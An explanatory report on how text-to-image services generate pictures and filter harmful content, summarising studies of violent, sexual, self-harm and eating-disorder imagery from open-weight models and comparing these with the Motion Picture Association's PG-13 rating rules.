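# Harmful image generation and PG-13 content limits in text-to-image services

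## How does a text-to-image service turn a prompt into a picture?

A text-to-image service, or image service, makes pictures from written descriptions called prompts. It consists of a text-to-image model, which is the neural network that produces a picture from the prompt, and the rules and filters that the company behind the service adds around the model. The company can state a limit on what the pictures may show, but it cannot know in advance what picture a particular prompt will produce.

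Midjourney, one of the best-known text-to-image services, tries to keep its pictures within PG-13, the US film rating which warns that some material may be inappropriate for children under 13. Unlike film raters, who watch a finished film, an image service has to apply its limit to pictures that do not exist until a user asks for them.

### Learning from captioned images

A model learns from pairs of images and captions, which developers collect largely from the web. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Princeton project that published its data along with its model. Its experiments used 168 million images from twelve public collections. Seven collections held real images, three held images produced by other image models, and two were used to train the model to draw legible text. A second AI system wrote a paragraph-long caption for every image.

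Such openness is rare. Zeng and colleagues point out that many leading developers publish a model's files without disclosing where the training images came from, so outsiders usually cannot check what a model has learned from. In *No Safe Dose*, an experiment on how training data affects a model's output, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) write that web-scale collections inevitably contain violent, sexual and hateful images.

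The commonest way of learning from these pairs is diffusion. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the version behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of models. Training runs as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers. At a compression factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels square becomes a grid 64 cells square, which saves a great deal of computing.
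2. The training program adds random noise to the grid, sometimes a trace and sometimes enough to drown the image.
3. The network receives the noisy grid, the noise level and the caption, and estimates what noise the program added.
4. The program compares the estimate with the true noise and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to shrink the error.

Training minimizes the average of ‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c)‖², where ε is the noise that the program added, ε̂ is the network's estimate of it, z is the noisy grid, t is the noise level and c is the caption in numerical form. Most leading systems now use a closely related method called flow matching, in which the network learns which way to move from noise toward an image. Zeng and colleagues ran 500,000 rounds of this training for a typical experiment, with 512 images in each round. Training produces a file of weights, and i1 has three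 billion of them.

### From words and noise to a picture

A text encoder first converts the user's prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Early models used encoders trained to match captions with images. Newer models often use a large language model instead, which handles long and complicated instructions better.

The model then starts from a grid of random noise. It uses the encoded prompt to estimate how to make the grid slightly less noisy, and the program applies that change. The program repeats this process, and Zeng and colleagues used 250 steps in their experiments. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, a mechanism called cross-attention lets each part of the picture draw on the words most relevant to it. After the last step, a decoder expands the small grid into a full-size picture.

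No step in this procedure checks the picture against a rule about violence or nudity. Training can make some kinds of picture less likely, but the model only moves from noise toward a picture that fits the prompt and resembles what it learned. A prompt also leaves most of the picture unspecified. "A street market in the rain" doesn't say how many people are there, what they are wearing or doing, or what expressions they have. The model fills in these details, and the starting noise helps determine how.

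### One prompt, many pictures

The starting noise depends on a number called the seed. Midjourney's help page *Seeds* compares this noise to television static. Users can choose any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295 as the seed, or the service will pick a new one at random each time. A single prompt therefore has more than four billion possible starting points, so nobody can inspect every picture it might produce.

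Fixing the seed removes much of this variation. Adobe's *Understanding Firefly API Seeds* states that the company's image generator, Firefly, produces the same image every time from the same seed, prompt and settings. Midjourney promises only "99% identical" results in version 8.1 and says a seed may not work in a later session. Ordinary users rarely fix a seed.

Many systems rewrite the prompt before generating a picture, partly because of how the models are trained. Zeng and colleagues found that training on long captions produces stronger models that do worse on short prompts, and that expanding the prompt helps correct this. The rewriter is itself a language model and can word the same request differently on each run, which adds a second source of variation. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of cultural values in generated pictures, accounted for this in a check on three open-weight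 systems, whose model files anyone can download, by drawing both a new seed and a new rewrite for each repeated image.

The starting noise changes from run to run, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable picture once and an unsafe one the next time. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) therefore defines a prompt's risk as an average over all the pictures it might produce. Many tests generate only one picture per prompt. Friedrich and colleagues did this when they gave a small research model 9,000 adversarial prompts, which are meant to elicit unsafe images, and 22.8% of the resulting images were unsafe. A second run with new noise could have produced unsafe images from a partly different set of prompts.

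This complicates testing. If a prompt yields an unsafe image 5% of the time, a tester who runs it once will probably see nothing wrong, but the chance of at least one unsafe image in ten runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) generates ten images per prompt and reports both the share of all images that are unsafe and the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image. If every prompt behaved like the one above, the same model would score about 5% on the first measure and about 40% on the second, so anyone comparing published failure rates needs to know which measure each one uses.

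Some services do not use diffusion at all. An autoregressive model builds a picture as a sequence of small pieces, choosing each on the basis of the prompt and the pieces before it, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. *LogicVal* (2026), a test of how well models follow logical constraints, places current systems as follows:

| System | Method |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Diffusion |
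| FLUX.1-dev | Flow matching |
| OpenAI's GPT Image | Autoregressive |
| Google's Gemini | Not published in enough detail to classify |

OpenAI declined to specify the method behind Images 2.0 when it released the model in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026).

Autoregressive models also produce unpredictable output, because they choose each piece of a picture by a weighted random draw. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) explains that image models often need to draw from a wider range of options than language models do, because a narrow range gives over-smoothed pictures with little detail. In a comparison using long prompts, *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) found that autoregressive models gave more varied pictures than flow-matching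 models.

### The model and the service around it

An image service adds other steps between the user and the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" in which the service can search the web, reason about a basic prompt and develop it further before producing one or more images. The model may then be working from text that the user did not write. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a later version, describes checks before and after the model runs. The model can therefore produce a picture that breaks the rules while the user sees only a refusal.

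*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested five models with external filters switched off to find out what the models themselves could produce. The results therefore describe the models alone. A service built on one of them could show its users far fewer harmful pictures, or nearly as many, depending on its filters.

Who controls the filters also depends on where the model runs. A hosted service keeps the model on the company's computers, so the company sees each request, can change its filters quickly and can block a user. An open-weight model can run on a private computer, where the owner decides whether to use any filter. Giakoumoglou and colleagues note that a consumer graphics card is enough. The developer cannot recall the model's files, and other people can train the model further for purposes the developer never intended.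 Some companies also host open-weight models with their own filters, so a user cannot tell from a model's name which protections apply.

Content control is possible at five points:

- Training data: the developer removes unwanted images before the model learns from them.
- Prompt: a prompt filter blocks or rewrites a request before the model runs.
- Model: the developer alters the network, or the way it generates, to suppress certain content.
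- Finished image: an automatic check examines the picture before the user sees it.
- Account: the company suspends people who repeatedly misuse the service.

OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 covers most of this list, though it mentions account suspension specifically for biological misuse. Fewer of these measures apply when a model runs on a private computer. Friedrich and colleagues argue that measures taken during training are more durable for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the files can remove defenses that operate only when the model runs.

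### Scores, thresholds and errors

Automatic checks rely on classifiers, models that sort their input into categories. An image classifier scores a finished image for a kind of content, such as nudity or gore. Lee and colleagues get such a score by prompting a model that takes images as input to choose between the labels "safe" and "unsafe". They then convert the model's probabilities for the two labels into a number between 0 and 1.

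Before a service can use scores to block images, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which an image counts as a violation. A lower threshold catches more harmful images than a higher one, but also more harmless ones.

Two measures describe how well a classifier works. Suppose a service produces 1,000 images, 20 of them harmful. Its classifier flags 15 images, and 12 of those are harmful.

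| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless | 3 | 977 | 980 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful, which here is 12 out of 15, or 80%. Recall is the share of harmful images that the classifier flags, which here is 12 out of 20, or 60%. If the service blocks every image the classifier flags, it blocks three harmless images and lets eight harmful ones reach users.

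Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for these measures. The classifier above labels 989 of 1,000 images correctly, but a classifier that never flagged anything would still label 980 correctly.

Precision also depends on how common harmful images are. Suppose the same classifier examines 10,000 images, of which again only 20 are harmful. It still catches 12, so recall is unchanged. But if it wrongly flags harmless images at the same rate as before, it now flags about 31 of them, and precision falls to roughly 28%. Precision measured on a test set full of harmful images may therefore be much higher than precision in ordinary use.

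All of this depends on which images count as harmful, and classifiers disagree widely about that. Friedrich and colleagues ran four of them over the same 7.94 million training images. Three flagged between 1.2% and 2.4%, while the fourth flagged 12.8%. Each classifier has its own policy on what counts as unsafe and how strictly to apply it.

Human judges also have to decide how much harm makes an image unsafe. Giakoumoglou and colleagues asked people to rate the harm in images as none, mild, moderate or extreme, and their main analysis counted even mild cases as unsafe. On that basis, 43.6% of the images from prompts designed to produce harmful stereotypes contained them. Counting mild cases as safe lowers the figure to 32%.

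## What kinds of violent, sexual and self-harm images can these models produce?

Open-weight text-to-image models with their filters switched off will usually produce graphic violence when a prompt describes it. They produce sexual and self-harm images less reliably, but all five models in an October 2026 study produced some of each. The measured rates depend partly on where researchers draw the line between harmful and acceptable images.

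### What belongs in each category

A common list sorts harmful images into seven categories. Each has cases that are hard to place.

| Category | What belongs in it | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Nudity, sexual acts, sexualized poses | A nude in a painting |
| Violence and gore | Attacks, wounds, blood, dead bodies | A surgical wound in a medical textbook |
| Self-harm | People injuring themselves, suicide, images that encourage either, and often eating disorders | A visual metaphor for suicide |
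| Hate | Symbols or scenes that promote hostility toward a group | A news picture of a racist rally |
| Harassment | Images that humiliate or threaten a particular person | A caricature of a politician |
| Shocking content | Disgusting or disturbing images, whether or not anyone is hurt | Monster make-up in a horror film |
| Illegal activity | Images that promote crime, such as drug dealing | A scene from a crime drama |

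In most of the hard cases, an image's content and its apparent purpose suggest different ratings. Giakoumoglou and colleagues, who ran the October 2026 study, asked their raters to consider both how graphic an image was and whether it seemed to depict or promote the harmful content deliberately. This helps with the racist rally, because their guidelines distinguish documenting a hate incident from promoting one. It helps less with the surgical wound, which is graphic but doesn't show an attack. The guidelines also give partial nudity as an example of "moderate" sexual content and make no exception for art, so a rater who followed them closely could mark a classical nude as unsafe.

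Metaphors are even harder to judge, because a candle going out may stand for suicide in one picture and old age in another. Under the same guidelines, an image is mild if its link to self-harm "requires interpretation", and the main analysis counts mild images as unsafe. A metaphor that most raters noticed would therefore have added to the self-harm total.

Overly broad rules against self-harm images can hurt the people they are meant to protect. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,294 people, 95% of whom had a history of self-harm. Some had posts removed because a photograph showed old scars, and about nine in ten of those who answered a question about this said the removal had harmed them. Platforms that ban self-harm images have to decide whether healed scars count, and image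 services face the same decision when a user asks for a portrait of someone with scars.

People agree much more about which images are sexual, violent or related to self-harm than about which are hateful or contain harmful stereotypes. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured agreement among their raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was about 0.85 for both sexual content and violence and 0.80 for self-harm, but only 0.62 for harmful stereotypes and 0.61 for hate. One image that divided the raters showed a rally with British flags. Some saw an exclusionary message, but the flags alone were not enough to tell whether there was one. All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, and a more varied group might have disagreed more.

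### What five open-weight models produced

Giakoumoglou and colleagues studied what someone with no special skill could produce. They used an open-weight language model to rewrite captions from real news photographs, turning each into a prompt for one of five kinds of harmful image: violence and gore, sexual content, self-harm, hate, or harmful stereotypes. The prompts described the harmful scene openly and used no tricks to get past a safeguard. The study gives no rates for harassment, shocking images or illegal activity.

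Five image models then generated images from these prompts and from the unchanged captions. Three were standard releases: Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. The other two, AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL, are versions of Stable Diffusion that members of the public trained further. Their distributors advertise that they can produce NSFW ("not safe for work") images.

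People rated a sample of 1,500 images, with about 250 from each kind of harmful prompt and 250 from the unchanged captions. At least four people scored each image for all five kinds of harm. The table shows how often the images contained the kind of harm requested in the prompt.

| Prompts asked for | Mild | Moderate | Extreme | Any harm of that kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 4.0% | 38.4% | 46.8% | 89.2% |
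| Sexual content | 9.2% | 32.4% | 6.0% | 47.6% |
| Hate | 18.4% | 7.2% | 20.4% | 46.0% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 11.6% | 27.6% | 4.4% | 43.6% |
| Self-harm | 11.6% | 7.2% | 15.7% | 34.5% |

Violent images stand out for their severity as well as their frequency. Nearly half of the images from gore prompts were extreme, which the guidelines define as graphic enough to be very likely to distress a viewer.

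The sexual images were much less severe. Only 6% of the images from sexual prompts were fully explicit, although the prompts asked for explicit scenes. The headline figure of 47.6% also includes milder images, most of them rated moderate, a level that includes partial nudity. It is therefore about eight times the share of pornographic images.

Self-harm and hate show a third pattern, with more extreme images than moderate ones. When a model depicted self-harm clearly, it tended to do so graphically, but many of the other self-harm images were mild. Counting only moderate and extreme images lowers the self-harm figure from 34.5% to 22.9%, but lowers the gore figure only from 89.2% to 85.2%.

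The unchanged captions served as a control. If the models had often added blood or nudity to ordinary news scenes, fewer of the harmful images could be attributed to the harmful prompts. Of the 250 control images, only two contained sexual content, one contained violence and none contained self-harm. This sample is too small to measure a rare failure, and some harmless prompts are riskier than a typical news caption.

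Harmful prompts also produced kinds of harm that they did not describe. Raters found violence in 16.8% of the images from sexual prompts and sexual content in 7.6% of those from gore prompts. A service that checks only for nudity would therefore miss the violence in some images from sexual prompts.

### Differences between the models

The five models differed little on gore but a lot on self-harm. The last column of the next table shows how many images from self-harm prompts contained violence.

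| Model | Gore prompts: violent images | Sexual prompts: sexual images | Self-harm prompts: self-harm images | Self-harm prompts: violent images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 98% | 36% | 58% | 86% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 96% | 50% | 28% | 72% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 94% | 66% | 60% | 72% |
| AbsoluteReality | 84% | 54% | 4% | 72% |
| SDXL | 74% | 32% | 22% | 58% |

Each percentage is based on about 50 images, so a figure near 50% could be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. The difference between 50% and 54% for sexual images could easily be chance, but the difference between 4% and 60% for self-harm is far too large to be.

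According to the raters, the two publicly retrained models did not produce sexual images more often than the standard ones, and FLUX.1-dev had the highest rate, at 66%. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also ran OpenAI's image classifier over their full collection, and it ranked the models differently. It flagged 45.8% of AbsoluteReality's images from sexual prompts and 32.6% of Juggernaut-XL's, but only about 10% of those from each standard model. The classifier did better on moderate and extreme images, which suggests that it reacts mainly to the most explicit pictures. If so, the retrained models may produce sexual images that are more explicit but not necessarily more numerous, which would explain both results.

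Many of the harmful images did not look real. Raters judged 30.9% of FLUX.1-dev's harmful images clearly realistic, compared with 63.3% of its safe ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had the highest rate of violent images, but raters judged only 1.7% of its harmful images clearly realistic. Implausible scenes scored lower on the realism scale however sharply a model rendered them, so far-fetched prompts probably explain part of the gap between safe and harmful images. Images that don't look like photographs can still distress or humiliate people.

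### Why self-harm prompts produced violent images

Self-harm prompts produced violent images about 72% of the time, roughly twice as often as they produced images that raters recognized as self-harm. An image can count as both, but at least 37% of the images showed violence without recognizable self-harm.

The prompts partly explain this. A text classifier gave the self-harm prompts an average violence score of 95.6%, close to the 99.0% it gave the gore prompts and far above the 12.6% it gave the original captions. The language model that wrote the prompts had depicted self-harm as bloody scenes, and the image models generated what the prompts described. Prompts about despair or isolation might have produced far less violent images.

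Self-harm is also harder than violence to show in a single picture. Blood or a wound is enough to depict violence, but a picture of self-harm must also make clear that the injured person caused the injury, which requires the right arrangement of hands, posture and objects. AbsoluteReality produced violence from 72% of its self-harm prompts but recognizable self-harm from only 4%. FLUX.1-dev produced violence just as often, but recognizable self-harm from 60%. This is most likely because FLUX.1-dev follows detailed descriptions better, so a more capable model may be riskier in this category.

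If a service filters images by category, its violence filter may stop many of these pictures, but it would miss a picture that presents suicide as attractive without showing any blood. That picture could be more dangerous to a vulnerable viewer than a gory one.

### Earlier Stable Diffusion models

An older study shows that these abilities are not new. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) tested ten versions of Stable Diffusion. They chose the five most downloaded from Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, and the five most downloaded from Civitai, which is popular for image models. They ran each of 40 prompts that named no real person 20 times on every model, producing 8,000 images. Another 16,000 images showed celebrities in compromising situations.

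None of the models refused a prompt. On average, only 35.5% of the images counted as safe. This figure must exclude the celebrity pictures, because nearly all of those did. Stable Diffusion 3, the newest model in the group, had the highest share of safe images at 55.1%, while a Civitai model called Epic Realism had 18.4%. These averages mostly reflect sexual content, since 30 of the 40 prompts asked for nudity or sexual acts and only ten asked for violence.

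An automatic classifier labeled the images, and its rules varied with the prompt. For a domestic-violence prompt, an image counted as unsafe if the classifier detected a weapon in someone's hand, a fight or a little blood. For a gang-violence prompt, it counted only if the classifier found it very bloody. A picture of a man holding a knife could therefore count as unsafe under the first prompt but not the second. Because the rules and prompts differ so much, directly comparing the 2024 and 2026 figures doesn't show whether models have become safer.

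Schneider and Hagendorff also examined who appeared in the pictures. Their prompts did not mention race, so the models filled it in. A second program then guessed the race of each person shown:

- White people made up 41.1% of those in the sexual images, and Black people 7.9%.
- Black people made up 12.4% of those in all the images but about a quarter of those in images of gang violence.

The second finding is serious because it matches a familiar racist stereotype, but it rests on only two prompts and did not hold for every model. Stable Diffusion 3 depicted almost no Black people in its gang-violence images. Programs that guess race from a face also make mistakes, especially on distorted generated faces. The study is good evidence that several popular models carried this bias in 2024, but weak evidence of how strong it was.

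The models also depicted male and female nudity differently. The classifier flagged 69.4% of the images from prompts for female nudity, compared with 30.6% for male nudity. More than half of the male images showed only the body above the waist, and 12% showed men with female genitals. Schneider and Hagendorff think the training images contained far more naked women than naked men. If they are right, a developer's choice of training images affects who appears naked as well as how often.

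The celebrity pictures were mostly harmless, because the person was unrecognizable or the scene unconvincing. Schneider and Hagendorff warned that this could change as models improved. Two years later, Giakoumoglou and colleagues reported that some of the sexual images in their study resembled real people, although the study had not set out to test for likenesses.

### Why these rates do not apply to hosted services

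These percentages don't measure how often a hosted service, with its filters on, shows harmful images to its users. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also had a program write their harmful prompts, and most people who use an image service want other kinds of images. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 at some service asked for gore and no filter stopped any of them. At a success rate of 89.2%, about nine of every 10,000 images would contain gore.

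Hosted services also differ in what they refuse. *Biased AI generated images of mental illness* compared several services' responses to psychiatric and other medical prompts. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused a neutral request for a picture of a person with a severe mental illness, while Midjourney refused none of the prompts. A failure rate measured at one service therefore does little to predict the rate at another, even for the same prompts.

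The tests of open-weight models are still useful to a company that hosts one because they show what its filters have to catch. They also show roughly what a person can get by running the same model at home without a filter.

### Eating-disorder images

Safety categories for self-harm can miss content that contributes to eating disorders. For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about the risks of generative AI for people vulnerable to these illnesses. They point out that many lists of AI harms place eating disorders under self-harm. An early version of a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons did this and covered only content that encourages intentional self-harm. It left out dieting advice and negative body image, which are both known risk factors for eating disorders.

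Thinspiration images inspire or pressure people to pursue an idealized body, often through extreme weight loss. They need not contain blood, nudity or anything else that a general filter screens for. They may show an emaciated person, an ordinary fashion pose or a before-and-after comparison. One expert told Winecoff and Klyman that pictures of fat people can serve the same purpose when a viewer uses them as a warning. The harm depends heavily on the viewer, and the model and its filter have no information about who that is.

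Generated images pose a risk that magazines did not. A user can ask for a body that shares their own age, height, hair color and ethnicity but is thinner, and ask again whenever their target weight falls. This concern comes from expert judgment, and the interviews did not measure how often people make such images or what happens to those people afterward.

There is some evidence that people make such images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2023), a campaign group that favors regulation of AI companies, found users sharing generated pictures and recommending image generators to one another in a thread on an eating-disorder forum. The forum had more than 500,000 users, but the group did not say how many took part in the thread.

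The group also tested three hosted services in mid-2023, with the protections that ordinary users would have met. Its researchers gave each service the same 20 prompts, many of which asked openly for thinspiration:

| Service | Prompts that produced harmful images |
|---|---|
| DALL-E | 2 of 20 |
| Midjourney | 6 of 20 |
| DreamStudio, from Stability AI | 11 of 20 |

Overall, 19 of the 60 attempts (32%) produced harmful images, and only three of those came with a warning. The test shows that these services could produce such images in 2023. It can't reliably rank them, because with 20 prompts each, the gap between DALL-E and Midjourney could easily be due to chance. The group's own staff decided which images were harmful, and the group did not report whether they judged them independently of one another. All three services have changed since the test, so the figures describe only the 2023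 versions.

More recent testing in this area has looked at written answers. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used Winecoff and Klyman's categories, including thinspiration, to grade three language models' answers to questions from an eating-disorder forum. The models gave safer answers when users said openly that they had an eating disorder. An image service might also respond more safely, but the study did not test one, and a short image request usually reveals much less about the person who wrote it.

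### What seeing such pictures does to people

Most of the evidence on self-harm images concerns real images rather than generated ones. *The influence of online images on self-harm* (Jacob, Evans and Scourfield, 2017) reports interviews with 21 young people who had harmed themselves. They went online about self-harm mainly for images, rather than for written exchanges.

*Viewing self-harm images on the internet and social media platforms* (Susi, Glover-Ford and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest summary, covering 15 studies. All 15 reported harmful effects, such as stronger urges to self-harm or a habit of comparing one's own injuries with other people's. Nine also reported protective effects, including relief, a sense of support and encouragement to recover. One of the studies analyzed 89 message board posts, of which about 52% described photographs of self-injury as unhelpful and 45% as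 helpful.

None of the 15 studies established that the pictures caused the harm. People who already feel an urge to hurt themselves may be more likely to look for such images, which would produce the same statistical link. One study followed people over time and found that those who had seen self-harm images on Instagram were more likely to report self-harm a month later. That makes a causal effect more plausible, but people who see these images may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

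Direct survey questions about the effect have produced very different results. In the survey by Marchant and colleagues, 76.8% of respondents with a history of self-harm said they had hurt themselves more severely because of content they had seen online. In *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* (2025), a national survey, about 17% of those who had self-harmed said they had done so because of such content. The two surveys used different questions and samples. Marchant and colleagues recruited volunteers, partly through a register for self-harm research, and most were young women and girls. Both surveys covered posts and videos as well as pictures, so neither figure measures the effect of pictures alone.

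It is unclear how far these findings apply to generated images. Susi and colleagues left out studies that looked only at fictional images, and their search ended in January 2022, before image generators were in wide use. Some of the effects they describe, such as comparing injuries with the person pictured or finding support from them, depend on the viewer believing that the person is real. But an image that directly provokes an urge to self-harm may do so whether it is real or generated.

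Experiments suggest that a generated picture can upset people about as much as a photograph. In *Beyond traditional stimuli*, Chiu, Sou and colleagues (2026) used three image generators to make neutral scenes and scenes of accidents, injuries and violence. University students rated each picture from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive). Across three groups of students, the negative scenes averaged between 2.5 and 2.7 and the neutral ones between 5.7 and 5.8, close to published ratings for the photographs that psychologists normally use. The students reacted this way even though many of the pictures looked artificial. The experiments measured brief feelings in young adults and did not include self-harm images or track later behavior.

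Researchers have begun to study how AI-generated pictures affect body image. Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) reports that Brooke Bennett, a body-image researcher at Clemson University, and her colleagues found that seeing AI-generated bodies makes people less satisfied with their own, even when they know the pictures are artificial. Bennett thinks this happens because viewers expect other people to believe the bodies are real and to judge viewers by the same standard. If she is right, labeling an image as AI-generated would not remove the harm.

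Other findings are weaker. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development*, a study of about 300 children in Mexico, found average body satisfaction of 2.1 among those with the most exposure to generative AI and 3.0 among those with the least. The study surveyed the children only once, so it cannot show whether exposure lowered their satisfaction or children less satisfied with their bodies used the tools more. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026), a review that includes this study, describes the body of research on generative AI and eating disorders as small and its findings as preliminary.

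## What does PG-13 mean for a film?

Midjourney took its PG-13 limit from film ratings. The Motion Picture Association, the trade group of the largest American film studios, rates films on a five-level scale, and PG-13 is the middle level.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | Nothing that would offend parents of younger children |
| PG | Some material that parents might not like for young children |
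| PG-13 | Some material that may be inappropriate for children under 13 |
| R | Some adult material; children under 17 need a parent or adult guardian with them |
| NC-17 | Adults only |

A PG-13 rating is a warning to parents, who decide whether their children may see the film. Children of any age can watch a PG-13 film in a theater without an adult. The association created the rating in 1984 after parents complained about disturbing scenes in PG films such as *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017) at the University of Pennsylvania.

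### How a panel of parents rates a film

The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) set out the rating procedure. The 2020 version still seems to be current, because the association's current instructions for filmmakers, *Submit a film*, refer them to page 12 of the rules for appeals, and the 2020 text covers appeals on that page.

Every rater must be a parent with no other ties to the entertainment industry. New raters must have a child aged 5 to 15, and they serve for up to seven years. Deseret News (2025) reports that the board has eight to 13 members. The association keeps most raters' names secret so that studios and the public cannot pressure them.

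Rating a film takes five steps:

1. A group of raters, including at least one senior rater, watches the completed film from beginning to end.
2. Each rater fills in a preliminary ballot.
3. The group discusses the film and settles on a rating. A simple majority is enough, according to the Motion Picture Association's *Resources & FAQS*.
4. Each rater fills in a final ballot, noting the content that made the rating necessary.
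5. The board adds a descriptor, a short phrase that tells parents the main reasons for the rating.

The raters try to predict what most American parents would think of the film as a whole. They do not judge its quality or social value, and they cannot make a studio remove a scene.

Even the most mechanical rule, which counts harsh sexual swearwords, allows for context. One use as an expletive normally means at least a PG-13, and a second use means an R. But the raters can keep the film at PG-13 by a two-thirds vote if they believe most parents would accept the words in that context.

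A studio that dislikes its film's rating can edit the film and resubmit it at no extra cost, and the senior rater will explain what would have to change. The studio can also appeal to a board made up mostly of people from studios and theater companies. The board watches the film, hears arguments from both sides, and can overturn the rating only if it was clearly wrong.

A rating covers only one version of a film. If the studio later changes the film, it cannot use the old rating for the new version.

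### What PG-13 allows

The 2020 rules describe each rating in a paragraph or two. The Motion Picture Association supplements them with *Common Descriptor Elements*, a far more specific online guide for parents. Deseret News reported the guide's release in November 2025 and quoted Scott Young, a ratings consultant who spent more than 30 years on the board, as saying it was the most information the association had ever given out.

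| Content | Usual limit at PG-13 | Where R begins |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Realistic or frequent, but not both realistic and pervasive or extreme | Graphic violence with clear injuries, such as torture or dismemberment |
| Blood | Some, with little or no lingering detail | Gore, open wounds, a strong focus on blood |
| Nudity | Brief or infrequent views of breasts or a bare backside, not sexual | Longer views of breasts, a brief full-frontal view, or almost any nudity in a sexual scene |
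| Sexual activity | Brief, muted and without nudity | Somewhat realistic or graphic scenes |
| Drugs | Infrequent marijuana use or misuse of prescription drugs, usually by adults | Hard drugs, or frequent or prolonged marijuana use |
| Themes | Any subject | No subject by itself; only the way a film depicts it |
| Suicide | An attempt, or a strongly implied suicide with a non-graphic aftermath | The act itself, or a detailed or graphic aftermath |

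These are tendencies, which the guide qualifies with "generally" and "usually" throughout. Some descriptors appear at more than one rating. "Bloody images" can describe an R or PG-13 film and occasionally a PG one, while "gore" always means R.

Film ratings are more lenient about nudity in art than about nudity in living people. A PG film can briefly show classical nudes like those in museums, and a PG-13 film can include some that are full-frontal. The ratings are therefore clearer about how to treat a painted nude than the guidelines that Giakoumoglou and colleagues used.

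The guide sets no separate limit for self-harm. It lists self-harm as an example of "violent content", a descriptor that can accompany a PG, PG-13 or R rating. "Disturbing" violence, which is PG-13 or R, can also include violence against oneself. A rater would have to judge a scene of self-harm by the general tests of realism, detail and blood. Under the guide, glamorizing drugs or smoking can count against a film, but the entries on self-harm and suicide contain no explicit test for glamorization.

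The guide's examples of mature themes include mental health issues but not eating disorders. A thinspiration picture with no nudity or visible injury would probably fit within PG-13, and perhaps PG.

The ratings are supposed to match parents' views, and the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents’ Views on Movie Ratings* (2026) gives some idea of how well they do. The association commissioned this survey of 1,502 parents in November 2025. When the survey asked about kinds of content one at a time, parents were stricter than the guide:

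- 77% considered suicide inappropriate for a PG-13 film.
- 69% considered brief nudity inappropriate.
- 63% considered gun violence inappropriate.

PG-13 films may contain all three. Yet 85% of the same parents said the films they had seen in the past year had the right ratings.

Parents may react more harshly to the words "brief nudity" than to a film that contains some, which could explain part of the difference. In another exercise, the parents rated imaginary films on a scale from 1 to 100, where PG-13 covered 37 to 63. A film whose only objectionable content was brief nudity scored 52 on average, near the middle of PG-13. However, the two questions also differed in form, and many parents might have chosen R even though the average was 52.

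### A standard that moves

The association expects its rating standard to change along with parents' sensitivities, and it surveys parents partly to keep up with them. The best evidence on how PG-13 films have changed is about guns.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *More gun violence seen in top-grossing PG-13 movies* (2013) describes a study of 945 popular films, published that year by Brad Bushman of Ohio State University and three researchers at the center. The researchers randomly chose half of the 30 highest-grossing films of each year from 1950 to 2012. Trained coders noted which five-minute segments of each film contained violence. For films from 1985 onward, they also noted whether a character fired a handheld gun to hurt or kill someone. Hunting and heavy weapons such as artillery did not count.

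Of the 420 films studied that were released since 1985, 396 (94%) contained some violence, but the amount of gun violence differed by rating. R-rated films averaged 1.54 segments with gun violence per hour, and G and PG films averaged 0.41, according to Ohio State University's *Gun Use in PG-13 Movies Has More than Tripled Since 1985* (2013). Neither figure changed much over the period. PG-13 films began with far less gun violence than R-rated films, matched them around 2010 and had exceeded them by 2012.

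A follow-up, *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies, 1985 to 2015* (Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson, 2017), added three more years of films chosen in the same way. PG-13 films still had more gun violence than R-rated ones. The Columbian reports that gun violence in PG-13 films rose from one segment per hour in 1985 to 2.63 in 2015. However, Ohio State University describes PG-13 films in 1985 as having almost no gun violence, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

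The comparison with R-rated films in any one year is also shaky. The sample contained only 15 films a year, and by 2013–15 only 23% of the top 30 were rated R. A typical year's sample from that period would have included three or four R-rated films, so one unusual film could shift the average. The trend over three decades is much stronger evidence.

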